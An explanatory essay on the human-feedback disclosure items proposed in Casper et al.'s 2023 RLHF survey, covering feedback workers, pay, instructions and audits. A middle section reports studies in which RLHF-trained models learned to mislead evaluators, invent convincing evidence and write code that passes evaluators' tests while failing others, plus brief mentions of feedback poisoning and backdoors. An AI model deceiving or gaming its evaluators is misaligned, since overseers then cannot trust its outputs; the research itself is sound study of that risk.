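# Casper et al. (2023) and the Safety Case for Disclosing Who Gives AI Systems Human Feedback

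## What the paper asks companies to disclose

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating their judgments, rate highly. By mid-2023 it was the usual way to turn a raw language model into a chatbot, and the developers of GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2 all used it. That July, 32 researchers published a long critical survey of RLHF. Near the end, they listed 11 details about a company's use of RLHF that could point to risks if disclosed. One is who rates the outputs, and how the company selected and trained those people.

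### How RLHF works

A developer starts with a pretrained language model, which has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. RLHF then adds three steps.

The developer first collects feedback. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, and the model writes two answers. Answer A is a plain yes. Answer B warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these drugs, and suggests asking a pharmacist. A feedback worker, a person paid to rate, compare or correct model outputs, reads both and picks the better one. (The survey's term is "human evaluator"; other writers say annotator, rater or labeler.) The developer collects many such choices.

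Next the developer fits a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict the workers' choices. It gives every answer a score, r. In the most common version the chance that a worker prefers B to A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a worker prefers either one is 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The loss function is the formula that measures the mismatch. Once fitted, the reward model can score answers that no worker has read.

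The last step is to optimize the policy, the field's name for the model being trained, which here is the chatbot. The chatbot answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Developers usually penalize the chatbot for moving too far from the original model, because otherwise it can start producing strange text that happens to score highly.

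Workers give their feedback at the collection stage. Developers may go back to them for more ratings, but between rounds, training relies on a model that imitates their judgment, so a mistake that many workers share can end up in answers to questions they never saw.

### The survey and its section on governance

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) is a survey of over 250 papers. It came out as a preprint in July 2023, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it later that year. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, and Xander Davies did the central writing. Another 25 people helped write and plan it, and five more served as advisors.

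Most of "Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" is technical. It sorts the problems of RLHF by where they arise (in the feedback, the reward model or the policy) and separates tractable problems, which better RLHF practice could address, from fundamental ones, which need something other than RLHF. It then reviews methods that might improve RLHF or make up for its gaps. Governance is covered in Section 5, a short section just before the closing discussion. That section raises the concern that competition between labs works against caution, and it mentions remedies that go as far as forbidding deployment until a model meets critical standards, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with new treatments. The disclosure list follows, under the heading of transparency and auditing.

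The paper's list is more modest than its abstract suggests. In the abstract, Casper et al. "propose auditing and disclosure standards", but in Section 5 they say that more specific policy prescriptions are beyond their scope and leave them to future research. They list details that "could be indicative of risks" and that auditors should take into account. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, their announcement on an online forum for alignment research, describes the contents more accurately, saying that they "discuss how standards for transparency and auditing could help to reduce risks".

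The firmest demand in the section appears in a figure caption. "Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" says there that companies using RLHF to train models for "high-stakes or safety-critical applications" should be transparent about key details with the public, auditors, or both. The demand therefore does not plainly cover every chatbot, and the paper doesn't say where high stakes begin, how long a description should be, how often a company should update it or who should check it. The paper calls the documentation of such risks an area of active work and points to two earlier proposals that might help, one for regular reports on what a system's rewards consist of and one for comparing language models on standard benchmarks.

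The list is the same in the July 2023 preprint and the September revision, but the revision adds a sentence about an investigation of OpenAI by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In July the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information. It contained 49 inquiries and asked for 17 classes of documents, according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023), and it covered internal policies on the oversight of human reviewers. Alston Privacy, another law firm's blog, describes questions about how OpenAI trained its models, which individuals took part and what role human feedback played. Casper and colleagues note that these questions resemble theirs, but that the FTC asked them in response to problems with ChatGPT rather than in advance. The FTC also had a different purpose,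 which was to investigate data security and false statements about real people. Its demand therefore shows that a regulator considered such facts worth having, but not that they predict whether a model is safe.

### The 11 items

Casper et al. divide the list into four groups, with five items on human feedback, two on the reward model, one on the policy, and three on what they call systemic safety measures.

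The first item in the human feedback group is a description of the pretraining process, including its data, even though this involves no feedback workers. The risk is bias that the model picks up before anyone rates its outputs.

Companies should also describe how they selected and trained their human evaluators, "to provide information about risks of evaluators being malicious, unrepresentative, or incapable". In the ibuprofen case, a malicious worker picks the dangerous answer on purpose, while an incapable one picks it by mistake. A group of workers can be unrepresentative even if each of them judges competently, for example if it leaves out older people who take several drugs at once.

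Casper et al. (2023) also ask companies to disclose how they chose the examples they showed workers. Outsiders could then ask whether those examples resemble real use and include enough adversarial inputs, which are designed to provoke bad behavior. If workers saw only polite questions from healthy people, the chatbot has had little training for anything else. If the examples came from a public application, where anyone can contribute, the company should also disclose what it did to prevent data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data.

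The paper also asks companies to disclose the type of feedback they collect, such as a choice between two answers or a score on a scale. Casper et al. are concerned about feedback that is too scarce or has too little detail. For example, a worker who can only choose between A and B cannot record that B is right about a drug but twice as long as it should be.

The last item in the group is a report on quality assurance and consistency between raters, so that outsiders can see whether the company controlled quality effectively. Consistency is usually measured by inter-rater agreement, which is how often two people give the same judgment of the same outputs. This measure is useful, but it doesn't show whether the judgments are correct. If every worker believes that ibuprofen is harmless, for example, they will all give the same wrong feedback about it.

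The paper asks companies to disclose the reward model's loss function and how they modeled disagreement among workers. Suppose that 60% of workers prefer answer B and 40% prefer A. Under the formula above, the reward model records only a gap of about 0.4 in B's favor. The gap is the same whether all the workers found the answers nearly equal or split into two camps with firm, opposing views. Treating the minority's choices as noise is a decision, and disclosing it lets an auditor judge how far the reward model misrepresents what people want. The paper also asks companies to report how they evaluated the reward model and what they found. The evaluation should include red teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a system fail.

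The policy item is the same kind of report on the chatbot itself, again with red teaming, plus tests for risky capabilities such as deceiving people. The systemic measures are a report on internal and external audits and red teaming, a report on the risks and failures the company expects, and the company's plans for monitoring the system after release and correcting failures.

A reader of the announcement asked whether the case for transparency was any stronger for RLHF than for other safety methods. The reply was that the main advantages are not unique to RLHF, but that some items on the list are specific to it. By a rough count, six of the 11 are: the four feedback items other than pretraining, and the two on the reward model. The other five would make as much sense for a model trained another way.

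### What the list leaves out

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) asks companies to disclose how they select and train their feedback workers, but not how they pay them. The common claim that it asks companies to reveal who these workers are and how they select, pay and instruct them is about half right. Casper (2023), a short summary published under the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, mentions neither pay nor instructions.

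No item calls for names or other details that identify individuals. To judge whether a group of workers is unrepresentative, an auditor needs facts about the group, perhaps its countries, languages, ages and professions, and a company could give all of these as totals. The paper doesn't specify these facts either. It names the risks that a company's description of its workers should clarify, but leaves the contents of that description to the company.

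It is less clear whether the list covers the instructions given to workers. A company that describes how it trained its workers would presumably mention that it gave them guidelines, and a generous reading of "trained" might include the guidelines themselves, but the list never mentions their text. That text can change which answer workers choose. Workers told to reward caution will choose the ibuprofen warning, while the same workers may well choose the plain yes if told to reward short, direct answers. A company could satisfy the wording of the item by writing that it recruited qualified contractors through a vendor and trained them on detailed guidelines, which would give an auditor almost nothing to work with.

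Casper et al. also write, elsewhere in the paper, that it is unclear how best to select and train human evaluators. An auditor would therefore have no agreed standard for judging even a full and honest description. Some failings would still be obvious, such as a medical chatbot whose raters had no medical knowledge, but finer judgments would be guesswork.

The list also omits feedback from models. Companies can have a model produce ratings or critiques in place of a feedback worker, and the paper discusses this practice at some length, citing experiments in which people disagreed with the AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. Yet the item on types of feedback covers only human feedback, and nothing on the list would require a company to disclose what share of its ratings came from people.

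### Where pay comes in

Section 5 discusses pay in a separate paragraph on social and economic equity, which cites Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid, through a contractor, less than two dollars an hour. The figure comes from *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a *TIME* article based on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. The contractor, an outsourcing firm called Sama, had about three dozen employees on the project. Perrigo put their take-home pay at roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Sama disputed this, saying that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax and that the $12.50 also had to cover costs such as infrastructure, benefits and supervision.

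These workers read passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, many apparently taken from the internet, and labeled them so that OpenAI could build a detector for toxic text. The detector served as a filter in ChatGPT and helped clean training data. This work was not RLHF in the sense described above. By Perrigo's account, nobody on the project compared chatbot answers. So the best-known fact about pay in this debate concerns a related job, and even a list that included the pay of RLHF evaluators might have missed it.

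The equity paragraph also says that companies should not choose human subjects simply because they are available or cheap. The paper takes this principle from the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics by a US national commission (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*), but the principle matches the report only loosely. The commission warned against choosing people for "their easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability". It did not mention low cost, although it did name the economically disadvantaged as a group in need of protection. It was also writing about research, which it defined as activity designed to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge. A company that buys ratings to improve a product may not be doing research in that sense.

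In that paragraph, Casper and colleagues treat pay as a question of fairness to the workers. They do not argue that badly paid people give worse feedback, which would make pay a sign of risk in the model and justify including it among the 11 items. The Belmont commission noted proposals that researchers tell their subjects how they were selected. Casper and colleagues ask companies to give much the same information to the public or to auditors, but no item on their list asks a company to tell the workers anything.

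## How feedback workers can affect a model's safety

Facts about feedback workers are evidence about a model's safety only if different workers tend to produce different models. Casper and colleagues give reason to expect this, because workers may be unrepresentative, incapable or malicious. Their survey also contains material for another argument about pay and instructions, but they don't propose any disclosure items based on it.

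An appendix to the survey helps to keep these apart. Researchers usually model feedback as the judgment of a single person plus some random noise. Casper and colleagues propose a more realistic model, which in simplified form is

y = f(v(x), H, c)

Here y is the feedback, such as "B is better", H is a worker drawn from a distribution of possible workers, v(x) is what the worker sees of the output x, and c is the context in which the worker judges it. In the full version, people and contexts also influence which outputs are judged. When a company describes how it selected its workers, it describes the distribution that H comes from. Deadlines, pay and instructions presumably belong to c, though the appendix doesn't name them. The 11 disclosure items cover c only in part.

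### Unrepresentative workers

A pool of workers is unrepresentative if its judgments differ systematically from those of the people the model will serve. The Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. Its inverse converts the share p of workers who prefer answer A into a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose a company hires 100 young, healthy workers, and 70 of them prefer the plain yes about ibuprofen (answer A) to the warning (answer B). The fitted score gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in favor of the plain yes. Among 100 older people who take several drugs, perhaps only 40 would prefer the plain yes. The gap would then be ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so the reward model would score the warning higher. Changing only the pool of workers reverses which answer training rewards. In a pool that mixes the two groups, the plain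 yes scores higher once young workers make up more than a third. Because training pushes the chatbot toward the higher-scoring answer, a modest majority among workers can lead it to give that answer almost every time.

Those numbers are invented, but real workers disagree a lot. Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three papers by OpenAI and Anthropic researchers, published between 2020 and 2022. Some rates compare workers with each other, and others compare them with the researchers. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. If every comparison divided workers in the same proportion, 63% agreement would mean a split of about 75 to 25, and 77% would mean about 87 to 13. The choice of worker pool could therefore matter a lot, although we can't tell from the rates whether disagreement is related to age, nationality or anything else a company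 could report.

Public information about the pools of feedback workers is old and sparse. Casper and colleagues write that roughly half of OpenAI's workers were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and that roughly half were aged 25 to 34. These figures come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which reported 22% for each nationality, or 44% together. The satisfaction survey sent out alongside the demographic one had 19 respondents. If the demographic survey had as many, 22% would be about four people. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nevertheless give the 50% nationality figure in the present tense, as a share of all OpenAI's crowd workers. For Anthropic, Casper and colleagues report a workforce that was 68% white, hired from an initial population that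 was 82% white. All of these figures are historical and describe pools from 2022 or earlier.

OpenAI's own researchers had argued that it matters who gives feedback. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) called the people who provide it "essential in reinforcing the desired model behavior". They wanted a model's labelers to include members of the groups it would affect, and they published the results of an optional, anonymous survey of their workers, who were more likely to be white and American.

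It is harder to say whether a different pool of workers would have produced a noticeably different chatbot. Casper and colleagues cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. They suspect this happened partly because OpenAI chose workers who agreed with its researchers, but they say the exact cause is unclear. Comparing a model before and after RLHF can't separate the workers' effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

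A better test keeps the outputs and the training method the same and changes only the raters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then trained separate copies of seven language models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. Copies trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than copies trained on men's. Copies trained on liberals' ratings showed about 5 points more emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives', and the difference was about the same between copies trained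 on White participants' ratings and those trained on Black participants'.

So the pool does change the model, at least a little, but there are reasons for caution. The language model GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs, so "less toxic" means less toxic by its standard, which matched human experts' judgments 85% of the time. The experiment also used direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. And people within each group disagreed widely, with agreement scores between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An auditor who knows that a rater is a woman or a liberal can therefore predict rather little about how that person will judge a given answer.

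In the same experiments, how the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by about 24 points compared with the untrained models. Averaging the ratings for each answer cut it by 23 points, but taking the majority view cut it by only 16. That 7-point gap is larger than any difference between demographic groups. An auditor who knew only the demographics of the pool would have missed it, though Casper and colleagues cover it in a separate item on how a company models disagreement.

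### Should workers be representative at all?

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that a company should choose feedback workers according to why it consults them. If workers extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for, the company should pick people who think like the designers. If they supply evidence about facts, it should pick people with the relevant knowledge, and if they supply evidence about what a community finds offensive, it should sample that community. If they have some authority to decide how the system behaves, as a sort of "mini-legislature", it should choose them at random from the population. Coyne suggests random selection for political controversies and experts for questions such as the right dose of a drug.

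On this view, the same fact about a pool of workers can be good or bad, depending on the purpose of the feedback. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning their model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne classes this as extension, and holds that complaints about unrepresentative workers are misplaced where extension is the goal. One could reply that the researchers aren't representative of humanity either, so the same complaint applies to them. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't filter them by agreement, which Coyne reads as a search for evidence.

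Agreement rates are ambiguous in the same way. High agreement is reassuring if the question has a correct answer, but if the workers are supposed to reflect a divided public, it suggests the company has filtered out that public's disagreement. So an auditor needs to know what the company wanted its workers for, which the disclosure list doesn't include.

Expertise and diversity need not compete, even on factual questions. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that people in different social positions notice different errors. In primatology, they note, explanations of animal hierarchies overemphasized males until more women entered the field. In the ibuprofen case, patients might notice that nobody would understand a technically correct warning. The argument is philosophical and rests on analogies with science, so it offers a reason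 to expect better models from mixed pools of feedback workers, but no measurement of the improvement.

### Incapable workers

Feedback workers who sometimes misjudge which of two outputs is better can make a model less safe, even if most of their judgments are correct.

Casper and colleagues give an example in which an evaluator compares two types of action. Type A is always worth 1 to the evaluator, who always recognizes this. Type B is worth 10, but the evaluator recognizes its value only 40% of the time and otherwise judges it worthless. The evaluator therefore prefers A in 60% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to favor A, even though the evaluator's estimates average 4 for B and 1 for A. The survey presents this as a weakness of comparisons as a type of feedback, and numerical scores would indeed have favored B. But the example illustrates the effect of evaluator ability equally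 well, because comparisons would also favor B if training raised the evaluator's recognition rate from 40% to 60%.

A more worrying possibility is that RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments.

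People approved of the models' outputs more often after RLHF, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were hardly more correct. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgments, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
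| Reading, reward based on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the outputs produced after RLHF. They used the full three minutes both times on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programming task. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models had learned to make more consistent arguments for wrong answers, invent more convincing evidence and write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others.

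These results are weaker than they first looked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the reading passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage at all. A model in that position can't learn to be right, and the obvious way to raise its score is to sound right. (Carroll is also one of the 32 authors of the 2023 survey.)

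Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three setups, the one based on users' preferences, and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but made the missing information unavailable again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The shortened passages therefore can't fully explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, where the code cut off about a third of the problems. The original researchers told them that limiting the information was intentional, which the 2024 paper doesn't mention.

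Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. But it is now unclear how often ordinary RLHF leads models to do so, and the increases in the table are probably overestimates. The experiment was also only an indirect test of whether better workers make safer models, because the people who judged the outputs were not the people whose preferences had trained the reward models. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare more and less capable evaluators. Their results do suggest that good qualifications are not enough, since skilled evaluators with a financial reason to be right misjudged about four in ten answers on the reading task even before RLHF.

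### Pay and instructions

The survey comes close to arguing that working conditions affect safety. It points out that companies often pay per example, which gives workers a reason to cut corners, and that knowledge workers increasingly pass tasks on to chatbots, which defeats the purpose of human oversight. Its second appendix says that "improved working conditions and quality assurance procedures" can address simple mistakes, but of the two, the disclosure list includes only quality assurance. By the survey's own reasoning, the list should include working conditions too.

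This argument is more about how companies pay workers than how much. Paying per example rewards speed even when the rate is generous. A low hourly wage may drive away skilled people, but it doesn't reward speed. An auditor would therefore learn less about the quality of feedback from the well-known figure of less than two dollars an hour for Kenyan workers than from a statement of what workers get paid for. Wen and colleagues paid by accuracy instead, giving $3 for a correct judgment on the reading task and $1.50 for an incorrect one. A company can do this only where it already knows the right answer, which it doesn't for most of the outputs it needs people to judge.

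Instructions are, in the survey's words, "a second layer of arbitrary choice" after the choice of workers. They can lead many workers to make the same error, which inter-rater agreement would not reveal. For example, Casper and colleagues note that asking people to select text that satisfies certain constraints can lead them to prefer evasive answers. A chatbot trained on such choices might answer every question about ibuprofen by suggesting that the user see a doctor.

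Vague instructions also cause trouble because workers can interpret them differently. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines told workers to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne observes that a worker could take this to mean company policy, community standards or their own opinion, and suggests that such confusion may partly explain why agreement rates are often low. If so, some apparent differences between workers come from how they understood the task.

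There is little direct evidence that feedback workers' pay or instructions change the trained model. Casper and colleagues cite no experiment for their claim about pay per example, and in 2023 they knew of no public research on the effects of instruction wording. Lodoen and Orchard cite work by Parmar and colleagues which found that instructions can bias the people who build datasets, and that this may make models look better than they are. But that work concerns datasets in general, not chatbots trained with RLHF. In 2026, Coyne still listed the effect of instructions on workers' judgments as a question for future research. Pay and instructions plausibly do change the model, and a company could test this cheaply by giving two similar groups of workers different terms or guidelines. Until someone publishes such tests, the case for disclosing pay and instructions rests mostly on reasoning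 about incentives and on what survey researchers know about the wording of questions.

### Malicious workers

Because RLHF at scale needs many workers, Casper and colleagues were concerned in 2023 that some might poison the data, though they thought it unclear how feasible such attacks were. Later experiments showed that corrupted feedback can make a model trained with RLHF behave harmfully.

Information about how the company vets feedback workers and who checks their work bears directly on this risk. Statistics on age or nationality don't, and a good score on an entrance test isn't reassuring either, since a saboteur may be very good at the job. The survey proposes better selection and better quality assurance as remedies, and the list covers both.

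### What better workers cannot fix

Casper and colleagues admit that their distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is soft. They count biased selection, careless mistakes and sabotage as tractable, meaning fixable within RLHF. This is encouraging for the disclosure proposal because companies can reduce these problems and auditors can check whether they have.

But the survey classes part of the risk from unrepresentative workers, and part of the risk from incapable ones, as fundamental. A company could recruit a perfect cross-section of the public and still train a chatbot that doesn't reflect many people's preferences, because a single reward model has to turn conflicting preferences into one score. If 30% of the population wants the ibuprofen warning, a representative pool will outvote them. Casper and colleagues regard this as a limit on AI alignment in general, not just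 RLHF.

The other fundamental problem is that people can't judge very hard tasks well, even with full information and plenty of time. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries of passages. Better training and pay might reduce that share, but they can't help once a task is beyond what any available person can check. Casper and colleagues expect this to be normal with models that outperform people.

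An auditor can therefore learn more from facts about workers for some tasks than for others. Pharmacists can check what a chatbot says about ibuprofen, so it matters a great deal whether the company hired any. If the same chatbot proposes a new drug, its raters may be unable to tell a good proposal from a dangerous one that looks good. A poor pool of workers would still be a warning sign, but an excellent one would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

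## Why disclosure might help, and who should receive it

Facts about feedback workers may be evidence about a model's safety, but disclosing them makes people safer only if the recipients understand them and can act on them. Casper and colleagues give three reasons to expect a benefit, which depend on different audiences receiving the facts.

### Three reasons for transparency

Disclosure might help partly because details about large training runs would show how a company normally scrutinizes its models. If a company can explain who rated its chatbot's medical answers and who checked the ratings, it has probably thought about the problem. The explanation is good evidence of this only if it is specific and true, and the reader can compare it with other companies' explanations. An auditor who has worked for several companies could make that comparison without publishing anything.

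Casper and colleagues also expect that transparency about efforts to reduce risks will improve companies' incentives and help outsiders hold them accountable. Accountability requires someone with power over the company, such as a customer who can leave or a regulator who can impose a fine. Publication reaches both, but a law requiring auditors to report to a regulator would also reach someone with that power. An auditor who reports only to the company has much less effect, although managers may choose more carefully if they know they will have to explain their choices.

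The survey's remaining reason, which it calls the most relevant, is that transparency would help researchers understand RLHF and track progress on its problems. To find out whether better training for feedback workers leads to safer chatbots, for example, researchers would need comparable facts from several companies over several years, and a confidential report to one auditor would not give them those facts. This reason therefore requires publication, though totals would often be enough and could be published months late. The survey itself could not have discussed how often workers agree if researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the rates.

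These are arguments about what transparency would do. Casper and colleagues don't describe a case in which disclosing facts about feedback led a company to train a safer model.

### The public or an auditor

Casper et al. (2023) accept disclosure to the public, to auditors, or to both. They acknowledge that publishing details critical to a model's capabilities could spread technology that people might misuse, but they argue that a company can often describe a safety measure without revealing how to build anything. When it can't, it can give the information to an auditor in confidence.

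For most facts about feedback workers, this answer is convincing. Knowing that a third of a company's raters are nurses, for example, wouldn't help anyone build a dangerous model. The main exception is information about defenses against sabotage. If a company hides test questions among the real ones to catch malicious workers, publishing those questions would let a saboteur know when to behave, so the company should show them to an auditor but not to the public.

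With private disclosure, however, researchers can't compare companies, and the public has to trust an auditor whom the company may be paying. False claims are also harder to catch, because the raters never see what the company says about them. If the company had to say publicly that pharmacists rate all its drug advice, raters who knew this was false could tell a journalist.

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI illustrates how little the public may learn. We know what the agency asked in July 2023 only because *The Washington Post* published a leaked copy of its demand. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* that outsiders rarely hear of such an investigation before the FTC closes it or takes action, and that many end without enforcement. According to The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies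 on Notice* (2023), the FTC can publish parts of what it learns when that serves the public interest. A private auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement may not have that choice. In September 2026, the FTC confirmed a new investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Washenko (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, reported subpoenas in October.

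A sensible approach would be to publish group totals about workers and a statement of what the auditor saw, but keep individual records and anti-sabotage measures private. Companies and their critics have not settled what to disclose. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters story about a dispute over what independent reviews of AI companies would make public.

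### An invented audit

In a hypothetical case, an auditor is examining a health chatbot, and the company discloses four facts. It hired the applicants who agreed most often with its own researchers on a screening test. It pays workers for each comparison they complete. Two workers who judge the same pair of answers agree 72% of the time. The reward model treats disagreement as noise.

Workers hired because they agree with the researchers may be unrepresentative. If the researchers are young and healthy, workers who think like them may also overlook what matters to older patients. The auditor would ask for the screening questions and the rejected applicants' answers, then show a few hundred of the original comparisons to a new panel that includes pharmacists and older people. The auditor would then test the chatbot on the subjects where most of the panel prefers the answer the workers rejected.

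Paying workers per comparison may encourage careless work, so the auditor would ask how long each judgment took. If a typical pair of answers totals 400 words, a person reading 240 words a minute needs 100 seconds to read both. A worker who usually decides in 20 seconds isn't reading them in full. The auditor would then check whether the chatbot tends to make mistakes late in long answers, where hurried workers would have missed them.

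The 72% figure is harder to interpret. Suppose that careful workers always agree, but that a share q of all judgments are careless coin tosses. Both workers are careful with probability (1 − q)², and otherwise they agree half the time, so

agreement = ½ + ½(1 − q)²

For 72% agreement, q is about 0.34, so about a third of the judgments would be worthless. The same figure could also come from a pool in which nobody is careless but a firm minority of 17% wants a different kind of answer, because 0.83² + 0.17² is also about 0.72.

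The reward model learns the same score gap from both pools, ln(0.83/0.17) or about 1.6, because about 83% of the recorded choices in each favor the same answer. Treating disagreement as noise means assuming that the workers are careless. The auditor could test this by giving workers the same comparisons again a few weeks later. Careless workers would match their earlier choices only about 72% of the time, while members of a firm minority would nearly always repeat theirs. If most of the minority took several medicines, the auditor would pose as a 70-year-old on three medicines and count how often the chatbot gave the ibuprofen warning.

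The chatbot might pass all of these tests. The four facts don't show that it is dangerous, but the auditor can use them to decide which tests are worth running. To follow them up, the auditor also needs individual judgments, timings and the answers of rejected applicants. The 2023 list, as worded, would not require a company to hand over any of these.

### Why access to the model is not enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need this kind of material. They distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it, and grey-box access allows some of this. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company made and uses the system, including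 its methods, documentation, training data and internal test results.

Facts about feedback workers belong to this last category. Even an auditor with a complete copy of the model can't tell from it who rated its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues use almost this example when they write that if a company trained a system on data from an unrepresentative group of people, this can suggest specific social biases to look for. They cite the 2023 survey in support, and four people worked on both papers, so the later paper develops the argument but doesn't independently confirm it.

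They argue against relying on black-box tests because a system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. The results depend on which questions the auditor thinks of, and such tests have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (harmful behaviors set off by a hidden trigger). A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Documentation helps auditors design better tests and trace a failure to the decision that caused it. If the company shares its own test results, auditors can concentrate on what it hasn't tried.

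The best evidence in the paper concerns training data. Researchers who examined widely used image and text datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked, but those datasets aren't records of human feedback. Casper, Ezell and colleagues don't report an experiment comparing auditors who had documentation about feedback workers with auditors who didn't, so we don't know how many more problems the documentation would help auditors find.

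They also argue that companies can manage the risk of leaks. Auditors could run tests through a restricted connection without copying the model, or work on the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality clauses and rules on conflicts of interest. Most of these precautions protect the model itself. A spreadsheet of raters' qualifications needs less protection, so it is one of the easier things to show an auditor.

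A poor audit can do harm by persuading the public to trust a system that nobody has examined properly. Casper, Ezell and colleagues therefore want auditors to state what access they had. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly links the assurance that internal auditors can offer to their access. Below a certain threshold, they can offer only "limited" assurance, not the stronger kind that the profession calls "reasonable".

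Access has improved little since 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outsiders' access to source code, training data and internal test results was still highly limited and that developers decided who got it. It listed what outsiders had received, including some unpublished documents, private assurances from companies and a single staff interview. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that companies are sharing less as competition grows, which makes black-box methods more attractive to auditors. Reduced sharing is a reason to improve these methods, but it doesn't make them sufficient.

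Documentation also goes out of date, for instance when a company changes vendors. Regular reports on rewards, which the 2023 survey cites as a precedent, would deal with this. Gilbert, who later worked on the survey, proposed them with Lambert and other colleagues in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A related paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presents them as a complement to model cards, which document trained models, and datasheets, which document datasets. Reward Reports would describe what a system is supposed to optimize and the risks of defining its objective that way. They were designed for reinforcement learning in general, so they don't focus on feedback workers. But in RLHF the reward is a prediction of those workers' judgments, so a report that left them out would omit the main source of the reward.

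### Is there anything special about RLHF?

The reader who questioned the survey's announcement had a point, and the reply conceded most of it. Openness about norms, incentives and technical progress would help with any safety method. This doesn't weaken the case for disclosure, but an auditor with two weeks might learn more from the pretraining data or the company's security than from its raters.

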